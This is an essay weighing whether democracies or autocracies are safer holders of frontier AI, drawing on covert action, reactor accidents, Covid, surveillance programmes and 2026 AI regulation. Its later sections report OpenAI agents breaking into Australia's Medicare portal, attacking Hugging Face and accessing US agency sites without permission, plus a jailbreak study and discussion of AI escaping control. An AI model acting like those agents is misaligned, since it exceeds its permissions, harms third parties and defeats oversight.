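During the Cold War the United States repeatedly used or threatened covert force against elected governments. *Democracy, War, and Covert Action* (Forsythe 1992) lists Iran, Guatemala, Indonesia, Brazil, Chile and Nicaragua. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert American attempts at regime change. Of these, 44 supported authoritarian forces, and at least six sought to replace a liberal democracy with an authoritarian regime. *Rule by Secrecy* (2026), an article on the campaign site Antiwar.com, quotes her figures.

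Chile had been continuously democratic since 1932. Its voters elected the Marxist Salvador Allende in 1970, and by August 1971 the CIA had begun a programme against him, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. The agency was widening its contacts in the Chilean military, trying to divide Allende's coalition, supporting opposition parties, helping hostile media and spreading propaganda. The military overthrew Allende in 1973. Lockhart (2019), in *How Effective Are Covert Operations?*, argues that the CIA's interventions in Chilean elections were not decisive and at most modestly effective. Even if he is right, the American government was willing to try them against a democracy.

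*Democracy, Foreign Forces, and War* sets out three replies from defenders of the democratic peace. They argue that the targets were not stable, long-established democracies, that covert action falls short of war as researchers usually define it, and that secrecy kept the usual democratic restraints from applying. The first reply does not fit Chile well. The last may well be correct, but if so, the restraints depend on people knowing what their government is doing.

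How damaging the record of covert action is depends on why democracies keep the peace with one another. Downes and Lilley (2010), in *Overt Peace, Covert War?*, point out that there are several explanations. If the reason is mutual respect, plotting against Allende is hard to explain. It is easier to explain if the reason is that voters dislike the burdens of war, since a covert operation burdens them little and they may never hear of it.

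Good Authority's *Why do democratic governments so often engage in violent covert actions?* suggests that accountability can encourage secrecy. Democratic leaders use force openly only when they think they can convince citizens it is legitimate. An attack on another democracy is hard to justify, so a leader who wants one has a reason to hide it. Consistent with this, the analysis found that people in democracies faced a considerably higher risk of secret American coercion than people under other governments. Many hostile uses of AI would be easy to hide. For example, a government could sabotage a foreign power grid with software, without a troop deployment that it would have to explain to voters.

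### From past regimes to AI holders

Researchers cannot randomly assign countries to be democracies or autocracies, so other differences between the two groups, such as wealth, can mislead them. Rich countries are more often democratic, and economic development also reduces human rights violations, although Armstrong and Davenport report that past studies found democracy to have a much larger effect. Causation can also run the other way, because a country at peace with its neighbours may find it easier to become or remain democratic.

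These studies also cover few countries like those that might hold frontier AI. A sample of 144 countries over 21 years gives about 3,000 yearly observations, and the United States can supply only 21 of them. Most of the rest describe states that could not dominate other continents even if their leaders wanted to, so an average across them is a weak guide to how one superpower will behave.

None of the samples includes a government with the kind of advantage Amodei describes. The closest case is probably the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. The United States used atomic bombs on two Japanese cities at the end of a long war, but did not use them against the Soviet Union when it could have done so without nuclear retaliation. This is only one country over four years, and a government could not use nuclear weapons to monitor a population or replace soldiers who refused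 orders.

The research bears more directly on repression at home than on the other two dangers. It supports preferring a well-established democracy as the holder, at least where the alternative is a government that would use AI to kill, torture or imprison its critics. The support is much narrower on aggression. Other democracies have good reason to expect that a democratic holder will not openly go to war with them, but autocracies and their populations have no such assurance. The studies do not measure accidents or loss of control.

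A government can treat citizens and foreigners very differently because it is accountable to the people who can remove it. Davenport notes that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government set out to identify and catalogue all noncitizens in the country from 25 foreign states. In war, the same accountability can protect one population at the expense of another. In *Bear Any Burden?*, Valentino, Huth and Croco (2010) found that highly democratic states suffered significantly fewer military and civilian deaths of their own in wars between 1900 and 2005, which they attribute to voters' pressure on leaders. Leaders can respond to that pressure by avoiding war, but also by choosing weapons that put fewer of their own soldiers at risk. AI-controlled drones would make it easier to choose such weapons, and would weaken Kant's reason for expecting citizens to object to war.

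## Which regimes handle dangerous technologies better?

Regime type may also affect how well a country prevents and handles accidents. Some argue that open societies find and fix their mistakes sooner because people can safely point them out. Others argue that centralized states decide faster and enforce their decisions better. Both could be true, since a government can be good at noticing problems but bad at acting on them. AI accidents have a short history, so much of the evidence comes from nuclear power and the Covid-19 pandemic.

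### Finding mistakes and acting on them

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper treated government policies as experiments whose effects nobody can fully predict. A government can correct a bad policy only if the people hurt by it complain and officials hear them. Popper thought even a well-meaning dictator would struggle to do this, because a regime that discourages criticism also loses the complaints it needs to judge whether its measures are working.

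The economist Amartya Sen made a similar argument about hunger, observing that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Newspapers report food shortages early, and a government that faces voters has a strong reason to respond. China had neither safeguard during the famine of 1958 to 1961, which killed perhaps 30 million people. Local officials competed to report record harvests, and according to Sen the authorities came to believe they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they actually had.

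Those officials had good reason to lie. Someone who brings a dictator bad news may lose their job or worse, and colleagues who notice become afraid to report problems, so little bad news reaches the dictator. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2018) gives the extreme example of the 1937 Soviet census, after which the state executed the civil servants in charge because the results were unsatisfactory.

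The case for centralized states starts with veto points, the places where someone can block a policy change. The political scientist George Tsebelis argues that policy is harder to change when more people hold a veto and when they disagree more. An American bill must pass the House and the Senate, win the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and survive any challenge in court. The Chinese leadership faces few such obstacles.

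But many veto points also protect people from abuse, so a democracy that removed them to gain speed would weaken that protection. They also stop some bad decisions. The Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to the famine, became national policy quickly because hardly anyone could block it.

### Measuring false reports

Measuring how much governments falsify information is hard because it requires knowing the truth. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) addresses this problem by comparing official economic figures with satellite records of light at night. Places tend to get brighter as their economies grow, and a government cannot easily fake the brightness of a whole country.

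The 2018 draft sets out the basic model, which in simplified form is:

ln(GDP) = a × ln(light) + b × autocracy + c × [ln(light) × autocracy] + country and year effects

If governments reported honestly, a given increase in light should go with the same increase in reported GDP under any regime, and c would be about zero. Martinez found that c was positive, meaning that autocracies reported more growth for the same extra light. The published estimate is that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. According to a Becker Friedman Institute summary with the same title, which describes data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, an autocracy with true growth of 2% would report 2.7%. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, Martinez said that democracies make up five of the 20 fastest-growing economies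 on the official figures and ten after the adjustment.

Martinez tested several other explanations for the gap, such as differences in how many people have electricity, and found that they did not account for it. The gap was also larger when growth was low and in the year before an election, when a government has more reason to exaggerate. It appeared in investment and government spending, for which statisticians rely on the government's own information, but not in exports and imports, which trading partners also record.

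The study measures what governments tell outsiders, and a ruler who orders false figures may know the true ones. Some evidence suggests that leaders are misled too, since Chinese provincial officials exaggerate the growth they report to Beijing, though Martinez thinks this may be specific to China. The result on trade is probably the most useful for AI, because it showed no exaggeration where someone outside the government held a second set of numbers. A safety test that only a developer and its own government can see therefore deserves less trust than one that outsiders can repeat.

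### Three reactor accidents

The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima happened in two democracies and one closed autocracy.

| | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 | Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 | Fukushima, Japan, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew of the weakness? | The manufacturer and the regulator knew that a similar valve had stuck open at another plant in 1977, but did not alert the operators | Designers knew that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power, but did not adequately warn the operators | The plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres |
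| When did the public hear? | After about four and a half hours, from local radio | After nearly three days, once Swedish instruments had detected the radiation | The same evening, though TEPCO took two months to confirm the meltdowns |
| Who investigated? | A presidential commission, Congress and the regulator | A government commission, which mainly blamed the operators; a Soviet inquiry in 1991 put more blame on the design | A parliamentary commission, a government panel and a private foundation |
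| What changed? | Operator training, control rooms, emergency plans and a new industry inspection body | Modified rods and fuel in similar reactors, and an international treaty on early notification | A new regulator and stricter standards that reactors had to meet before restarting |

In each country, someone knew about the weakness beforehand, but that knowledge did not lead to action in time. TEPCO gave its tsunami estimate to the Japanese regulator four days before the wave arrived. Free elections and a free press had not forced TEPCO to disclose it in the preceding three years. The parliamentary commission later called the disaster "man-made" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO.

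The regimes differed more in what they did afterwards. Soviet authorities let the May Day parade in Kyiv go ahead five days after the Chernobyl explosion, and children in the region kept drinking contaminated milk, which contributed to thousands of later cases of thyroid cancer. Earlier warnings would have prevented many of these cases. Yet Soviet leaders had enormous resources once they decided to act. They took a day and a half to order the evacuation of Pripyat, but over a thousand buses then took its nearly 50,000 residents out in a few hours.

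Fukushima is a fairer comparison with Chernobyl than Three Mile Island is, because it was also a very severe accident. Three Mile Island released little radiation and its owner had less to hide, so using it alone would make democracies look too good. The Japanese public heard of the emergency the same day, but TEPCO's president told staff to avoid the word "meltdown", and the company admitted that instruction only in 2016. Three accidents are too few to separate the effect of the regime from that of reactor design, national wealth or the decade.

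Military nuclear sites had a worse record under both kinds of government. In September 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant, and the government did not acknowledge it until 1989. Two weeks later a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs caught fire at Windscale. The British public learned of the fire within days, and officials destroyed local milk, but Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full report, which stayed secret for 30 years. Britain was still much more open than the Soviet Union, but probably less open than it would have been about a civilian plant. Democracies may also be less open about accidents involving AI on classified networks.

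### The pandemic

China's response to Covid-19 supports both the claim that authoritarian governments suppress warnings and the claim that they can act forcefully in a crisis. On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about a new illness resembling SARS. Police reprimanded him a few days later for spreading rumours. Officials did not publicly confirm that the virus passed between people until 20 January. Wuhan's mayor later said on state television that he had needed permission from above to release information. On 23 January the government closed off the city of 11 million people and largely stopped the outbreak within about two months.

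Other autocracies also moved quickly once the danger was public. In *Rights and Deaths* (2020), the political scientists José Antonio Cheibub, Ji Yeon Jean Hong and Adam Przeworski found that democracies were slower than autocracies to impose restrictions. Some of that delay came from respect for civil liberties, and some democracies avoided the delay. After handling an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, badly in 2015, South Korea changed its rules so that officials could approve new tests quickly. In early 2020 it was testing people on a large scale while the United States was still struggling with faulty kits.

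Researchers prefer to compare countries' Covid records by excess deaths, the number above what earlier years would predict, because reported deaths depend on testing and honesty. Early comparisons used reported deaths, which made democracies look bad because they reported more. The World Health Organization estimated that Russia had more than a million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, while its official daily count recorded only about 300,000 Covid deaths. In a 2022 study, Vageesh Jain, Jonathan Clarke and Thomas Beaney found that more democratic countries tended to have lower excess mortality. But democracies varied widely. New Zealand had fewer deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021, while Peru had one of the worst tolls in the world.

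China kept its strict controls until December 2022, long after vaccines were available, then dropped most of them abruptly after street protests. Many of its oldest citizens had not had enough doses. The government initially announced about 60,000 hospital deaths. Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023), who used university obituaries and internet searches, estimated 1.87 million excess deaths in two months, or about 130 per 100,000 people. The United States reported about 330 Covid deaths per 100,000 over the whole pandemic. Within China, then, the controls probably saved more lives than were lost through the early concealment and the disorderly exit. People elsewhere were harmed by the weeks lost in January 2020 and gained little from the lockdown.

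### Binding rules in China, promises in Washington

The Chinese government has regulated AI through a series of narrow rules. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* says this approach lets regulators respond more quickly than a single comprehensive law would. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, and others now cover deepfakes, generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound), the labelling of AI-made content, research ethics and chatbots that imitate people.

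In China, companies that offer generative AI to the public must register it if it could shape public opinion or mobilize people. They file the algorithm with the national internet regulator and the service with its provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the process, 446 of them that year (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026).

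These rules are binding, but they mostly address what AI tells the public. After the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* described Chinese regulators as focused on political content and information security rather than catastrophic misuse or loss of control. A new clause on AI in the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, promises better risk monitoring, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that it creates no new legal requirements. China also relies on trust for frontier systems. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* cites the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, who says the rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The rules depend mainly on researchers' ethics and prompt reports to the government.

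The American federal government has asked AI companies for promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed an accord at the White House. Each company agreed to adopt internal controls, assign a team to them, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee review the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism.

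The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A separate voluntary framework for government testing, agreed in August, was not public (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

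American companies face some binding rules. California, New York and Illinois have passed AI transparency laws. Amodei says Anthropic supported them so that developers would have to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. No federal law requires this. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that on the day of the accord, the Speaker of the House promised "steady hands" but no legislation.

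Gardels (2026), in *Why China Will Rule AI*, argues that open societies have no core institution able to impose control on AI. Scientists' warnings get lost among conflicting interests, legislators are slow, and the public suspects that executives who ask for regulation want to shut out competitors. He argues that the Chinese Communist Party can simply act, and he expects it to block any machine that threatens its dominance.

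Gardels is right about the speed, but a government must also recognize the right danger. He reproduces a list of AI threats from China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, which covers political and ideological security, cyberattacks, espionage and military struggle but has no heading for AI escaping human control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledges that risk but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely to happen soon. If the leadership changed its mind, it could probably impose new rules within weeks, but it is unclear whether anyone would be willing to tell it that its priorities were wrong.

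American voters already made a correction of sorts in the November 2026 midterms, when candidates from both parties campaigned on worries about AI and Democrats won both houses of Congress. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, predicts hearings and subpoenas on how the executive branch handles AI and how companies test their models. These would bring out information, but turning it into law is harder because Trump opposes federal AI legislation and can veto it.

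### What the laboratories' records show

Anthropic argues that Chinese developers are less careful than American ones. By its count, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also cites a test of DeepSeek's R1-0528 model by CAISI, the American government's testing centre. Under a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models.

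The company has an interest in this comparison, CAISI is part of a rival government, and R1-0528 dates from May 2025. Newer evidence supports the same conclusion, though less precisely. Anthropic mentions an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused dangerous weapons requests far less often than American frontier models. Concordia AI reports that the Chinese state-affiliated think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, a finding that is harder to dismiss as American self-interest because the tester is Chinese.

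Companies from several countries made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that compliance was patchy worldwide and that no Chinese signatory had met its commitments. Several people who met Asia Society researchers in Shanghai blamed American export controls in part, because laboratories short of computing power have less to spare for testing. If they are right, the controls make Chinese AI less safe, even though they are meant to keep AI in safer hands.

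Refusal tests measure whether a model will help a malicious user, not whether a laboratory can contain its own systems. The worst known containment failures are American. They include the attack on Hugging Face and a June 2026 breach in which an OpenAI agent broke into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Days later, OpenAI published a list of incidents that omitted the breach.

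Görgen adds that OpenAI's agents had also accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the SEC, the financial regulator, without the company noticing. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found those intrusions. The New York Times reported that, months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI employees had warned that the company was not monitoring new models adequately during tests, and that managers wanted the tests to keep to the release schedule.

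As at Fukushima, people inside the organisation knew of a weakness and the organisation carried on. A company in a democracy is still a hierarchy, and its staff cannot vote out its managers. Correction came mostly from outside, through researchers, reporters, the Australian prime minister and a lawsuit in California. OpenAI did halt the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House accord, but another intrusion had occurred on 20 September, weeks after the company announced new safeguards.

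No comparable public list of incidents exists for Chinese laboratories. Their agents may be less capable or have had fewer chances to escape. Failures may also have gone unreported, since a Chinese researcher or journalist who found one would have less freedom to publish it. Counting known incidents therefore makes the more open country look worse, as counting reported Covid deaths does. Although the American record is good evidence that laboratories in a democracy can lose control of their agents, it does little to show that Chinese laboratories do so less often.

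### Errors that allow no second try

Popper's method of correction assumes that a society survives its mistakes and can try something else. If an AI system escaped for good or helped someone start a catastrophic pandemic, even an excellent inquiry afterwards would be of little use. Amodei raises a related problem, the Collingridge dilemma. The effects of a new technology are hard to foresee while it is easy to control, and by the time they are clear, they may be hard to manage. He estimates that Congress can take several years to act, and in June 2026 he thought the policy steps under way were at least a year behind the technology.

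An open society keeps its advantage if small failures come before a large one. The valve that stuck open in 1977 was such a warning, and regulators might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island if they had acted on it. The Medicare breach could be another, since the damage was slight and the cause was an agent acting where it had no permission. Outsiders can learn from a near miss only if they hear of it, which favours countries where people can publish such things. The advantage shrinks if AI improves so fast that the next failure comes before anyone has dealt with the last one, and it disappears if the first serious failure is irrecoverable.

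Centralized decision-making is not clearly better suited to technologies where mistakes cannot be reversed. A centralized government can start a dangerous project as quickly as it can stop one, and a quick reversal will not help after a fatal error. Publishing a model's weights is a small example of an irreversible step, because nobody can recall the copies. Chinese companies have often done this, and so have American and European ones.

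Someone has to check for errors of this kind before the step is taken. Democracies already do this with aircraft and medicines by giving an agency standing authority to refuse approval, so it doesn't need a new law each time. China's registration system also checks in advance, though mainly for content. Neither the United States nor China has an equivalent for frontier AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions, and that China has a similar problem with a different structure.

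Amodei proposes to fill the American gap by requiring outside testing and letting the government block or reverse a model's release. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own training and security tests. A check at release would have come too late to stop them, so inspectors would need authority to enter a laboratory while it is still building the model.

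## What have democracies done in secret, and how did it come to light?

Democratic governments have built weapons, spied on their citizens and drugged some of them without telling voters, and often without telling most legislators. This record is the strongest historical objection to trusting a democracy with frontier AI, because democratic checks, including laboratory inspections, work only if someone finds out what the government is doing.

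### Six secret programmes

President Franklin Roosevelt approved the work that became the Manhattan Project in October 1941. Congress could have acted as a check because it had to fund the atomic bomb, but the War Department hid the money under vague budget headings. In 1944 officials told a few leaders of each chamber, who agreed to pass the funds without debate. Senator Harry Truman nearly found out in 1943, when his committee on wartime spending asked about a huge plant in Washington state, but he dropped the matter at the secretary of war's request. He became vice-president in January 1945 but got no proper briefing until Roosevelt died in April. By then, Soviet spies had been reporting on the project for years. The government itself revealed the bomb after dropping one on Hiroshima, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian commission to run atomic energy and a joint committee to oversee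 it. The project is the closest precedent for a democracy building a decisive technology, and voters had no say in whether to build or use it. Unlike the other cases, it was not an abuse, because wartime secrecy had an obvious justification.

In April 1953, CIA director Allen Dulles approved MKUltra, a program in which the agency tested LSD and other drugs, sometimes on people who did not know they were taking part. Congress funded the CIA but rarely asked how it spent the money. In 1963, the agency's inspector general objected to testing people without their knowledge. The public learned of the drug tests only in June 1975, from a commission that President Gerald Ford had appointed after a newspaper reported other CIA abuses. In February 1976, Ford banned intelligence agencies from testing drugs on people without their informed consent.

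J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, started COINTELPRO in 1956 to disrupt the Communist Party, and later extended it to the Ku Klux Klan, civil rights groups and opponents of the Vietnam War. Agents forged letters, spread rumours and tried to break up marriages. Successive attorneys general, who were Hoover's superiors, should have stopped this, but he told them little about his methods. In March 1971, burglars broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent its files to newspapers and politicians. One page included the unfamiliar word "COINTELPRO", and a television reporter, Carl Stern, sued to find out what it meant. A Senate committee under Frank Church investigated in 1975, and the attorney general issued rules for domestic investigations in 1976.

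In 1998, Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, began collecting in bulk the records of who phoned whom. The domestic security service, MI5, followed in 2005. Ministers authorised this under one broadly worded clause of a 1984 telecommunications law. Parliament was the natural check, but Nick Clegg, deputy prime minister from 2010 to 2015, later wrote that even within government only a handful of ministers knew. The government admitted the collection in November 2015, after leaks about other surveillance and a lawsuit by the campaign group Privacy International. A tribunal ruled that the collection had breached human rights law until the government admitted it. Parliament responded in 2016 by giving the agencies explicit power to continue, with new safeguards.

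The NSA collected similar records of Americans' calls. President George W. Bush authorised the programme in October 2001, after the attacks of 11 September. From 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which considers government surveillance requests in secret, approved it. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the court's orders, and The Guardian published it in June 2013. In May 2015 an appeals court found that the statute cited to justify the programme had never allowed it, and Congress voted to end the programme the next month.

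The improper FBI searches were of data collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The collection also captures messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and FBI agents can search the collected data for those Americans. In March 2017 the FBI searched for some 70,000 identifiers, such as email addresses, against the advice of its general counsel. The surveillance court later ruled that the FBI's procedures had broken the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The public learned of this when the government released the ruling in October 2019, as the Brennan Center's *How the FBI Violated the Privacy Rights of Tens of Thousands* (2019) describes. The FBI also ran baseless searches for protesters, journalists, members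 of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026). Congress tightened the rules in April 2024.

### How long exposure took

| Programme | Began | Exposed | Main reform | Years hidden | Years from exposure to reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | October 1941 | August 1945 | August 1946 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| MKUltra | April 1953 | June 1975 | February 1976 | 22.2 | 0.7 |
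| COINTELPRO | August 1956 | March 1971 | March 1976 | 14.6 | 5.0 |
| British bulk phone records | 1998 | November 2015 | November 2016 | about 17 | 1.0 |
| NSA bulk phone records | October 2001 | June 2013 | June 2015 | 11.7 | 2.0 |
| Improper FBI searches | March 2017 or earlier | October 2019 | April 2024 | at least 2.6 | 4.5 |

The median programme stayed hidden for about 13 years, and the median reform came a year and a half after exposure, so most of the delay came before the public knew. The FBI searches had the shortest known delay, probably because a court reviewed Section 702 every year and the law required the government to publish the court's important opinions.

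These delays are very long compared with the pace of AI progress. Amodei points out that AI models could hardly program four years ago and now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. If a secret AI programme began today and took the median time to come to light, the public would hear of it around 2040. Even a delay of 2.6 years is several times as long as the six-to-nine-month lead of American models over Chinese ones, so a government could misuse its lead and lose it before voters knew.

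Secrets might come out sooner when private companies also know them. In December 2026, reporters described the talks between AI companies and the NSA about encryption, which had begun only that summer. But those talks involved several companies, and a model on a classified network may have far fewer people around it who can talk to reporters.

### Why the overseers failed

In several of these cases, some overseers knew at least part of what was happening but could do little about it. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall knew that the NSA was collecting phone records. In 2011 they warned that the government had secretly reinterpreted the law, but classification rules stopped them from saying how.

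The statute let the government demand business records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Government lawyers argued that everyone's phone records were relevant, because investigators would need some of them and could not know in advance which ones. The surveillance court accepted this argument for years, but no judge explained the reasoning in an opinion until August 2013, after Snowden's leak. A citizen who read the statute carefully would have had no reason to think it covered records of every call in the country.

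Legislators also lacked the help or information they needed to evaluate secret programmes. After a briefing on the NSA's programmes in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and could not evaluate the activities without consulting his staff, which the secrecy rules forbade. In 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not share the administration's explanation of the phone-records programme with other members before they voted to extend the law the programme relied on. A legislator would probably find a classified AI system even harder to judge alone, because a new instruction can change what it is used for.

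Some officials gave overseers false information. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", then added "not wittingly". In 2009, the surveillance court had discovered that the NSA had also misdescribed its work to the judges. The agency had said it automatically checked new call records only against phone numbers it had good reason to suspect, but just 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on its list met that standard.

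Secrecy also kept cases out of open court. The Nation's *How the Government Misled the Supreme Court on Warrantless Wiretapping* recounts how the magazine and other groups challenged the 2008 law that contains Section 702. In early 2013 the Supreme Court agreed with the government that they had no standing to sue, because they could not prove that anyone had monitored them. Government lawyers had assured the justices that someone would be able to challenge the law, since prosecutors would tell defendants when evidence came from this surveillance, but prosecutors had not been doing so.

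### Section 702 in late 2026

The 2024 reform required FBI agents to record why they searched for an American and to get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. The Justice Department had to audit the searches. But in August 2024 the department found that an FBI "filtering" tool let agents search the data without any of these steps. The department shut the tool down in early 2025.

In March 2026 the surveillance court issued a secret opinion. According to press reports summarized by the Brennan Center, the FBI had another tool of the same kind, the NSA and CIA used similar ones, and the Justice Department seemed to approve. In 2025 an inspector general had found that the FBI was following its search rules better, according to California Insider, but uncounted searches could have made that improvement look larger than it was.

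Despite its objections, the court approved another year of collection in the same opinion, according to *Senators* (2026), a VPNLab.io article relaying WIRED's reporting. Senators had wanted to read the opinion before voting on renewing the law, according to The American Prospect (2026). In September, the government missed the legal deadline for declassifying it (Baratta, 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*). In October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded to know which officials were responsible.

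Section 702 expired in June, but collection under it can continue until 17 March 2027 because existing court orders remain in force (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Supporters call the power indispensable, and the government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on it (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*).

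The main proposed reform would require agents to get a court order before they search for an American. An amendment requiring this failed in the House in April 2024 in a 212–212 tie. Opponents argue that it would slow urgent investigations. Reform looks more likely once the new Congress meets in January, so supporters of the existing law hope to act first. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes a plan to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill. He quotes Representative Jim Himes, the Democrat likely to chair the House Intelligence Committee, who expects a renewal early next year to be "very different". Any correction voters make in November may therefore come too late, even though the opinion that would best inform their votes is nine months old.

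### Data that agencies can buy

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over records of where a customer has been. But many phone apps also record locations, and their makers sell the data to brokers, who resell it. American agencies say they need no warrant for something anyone can buy. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought location data on this basis, and the NSA has confirmed buying records of Americans' internet use. A 1986 privacy law restricts what phone and internet companies can give the government directly, but it does not stop them from selling some of the same records to a broker, who can then sell them to the government.

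Until recently, the sheer amount of data gave people some protection. A broker's file usually lists devices rather than names. To identify an owner, an analyst might see where a phone is kept overnight, match the address to other records, and then work through months of its movements. An agency could do this for only a few suspects. An AI system could do it for millions of people, add their purchases and browsing, and pick out everyone who attended a protest or visited a particular clinic.

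An OpenAI researcher writes in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Windows on Theory) that language models can already identify anonymous writers on a large scale. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, warned a federal court about applying AI to the large amounts of data that the Defense Department and other agencies collect.

The House voted in April 2024 to require a court order for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on the bill. Amodei wants Congress to close the gap, and the privacy group EPIC wants it to do so as part of any renewal of Section 702.

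### A test of "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's contractual bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans raised the question of whether the law sufficiently limited the government's use of AI. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 24 February he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and that Anthropic refused.

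After the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage. He also told defence contractors not to do business with it.

The department said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, and Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a spokesman calling it illegal. If so, Anthropic's restriction would have barely limited the department. But no federal statute clearly prevents an agency from buying Americans' data and having a model search it, so a promise to act lawfully would not rule out what Anthropic feared. The law on autonomous weapons is similarly loose. The main limit is the department's own directive, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of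 force, and the department can rewrite it.

The department also had a democratic argument. Todd Blanche, now the attorney general, wrote that control of the military belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, which is a strong argument against letting companies decide military policy. But a seller that states its conditions openly leaves the government free to buy elsewhere.

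OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department. According to the Windows on Theory account, the agreement prohibits domestic mass surveillance, including the analysis of commercially available data about people in the United States, and bars OpenAI's models from directing lethal autonomous weapons. It allows the company to build in safeguards and send engineers to work with the department. For now, OpenAI will not serve the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, and it has promised to announce any change.

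On purchased data, these terms are stricter than the law. But they do not rule out mass surveillance of foreigners or bind domestic agencies outside the deal, such as the FBI. The public has seen only excerpts. The OpenAI researcher welcomes the terms but thinks their effect will depend mainly on whether the company can monitor how the department uses its models, which is harder on classified networks.

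Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results so far. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and denied it due process. She called the government's evidence "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). MeriTalk reported that her ruling blocked one designation but left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

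On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a broader 2018 law. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive, because Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version. One reason the department gave was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. The company suggested this was a misunderstanding. Other suppliers have good reason not to ask such questions if asking can count against them.

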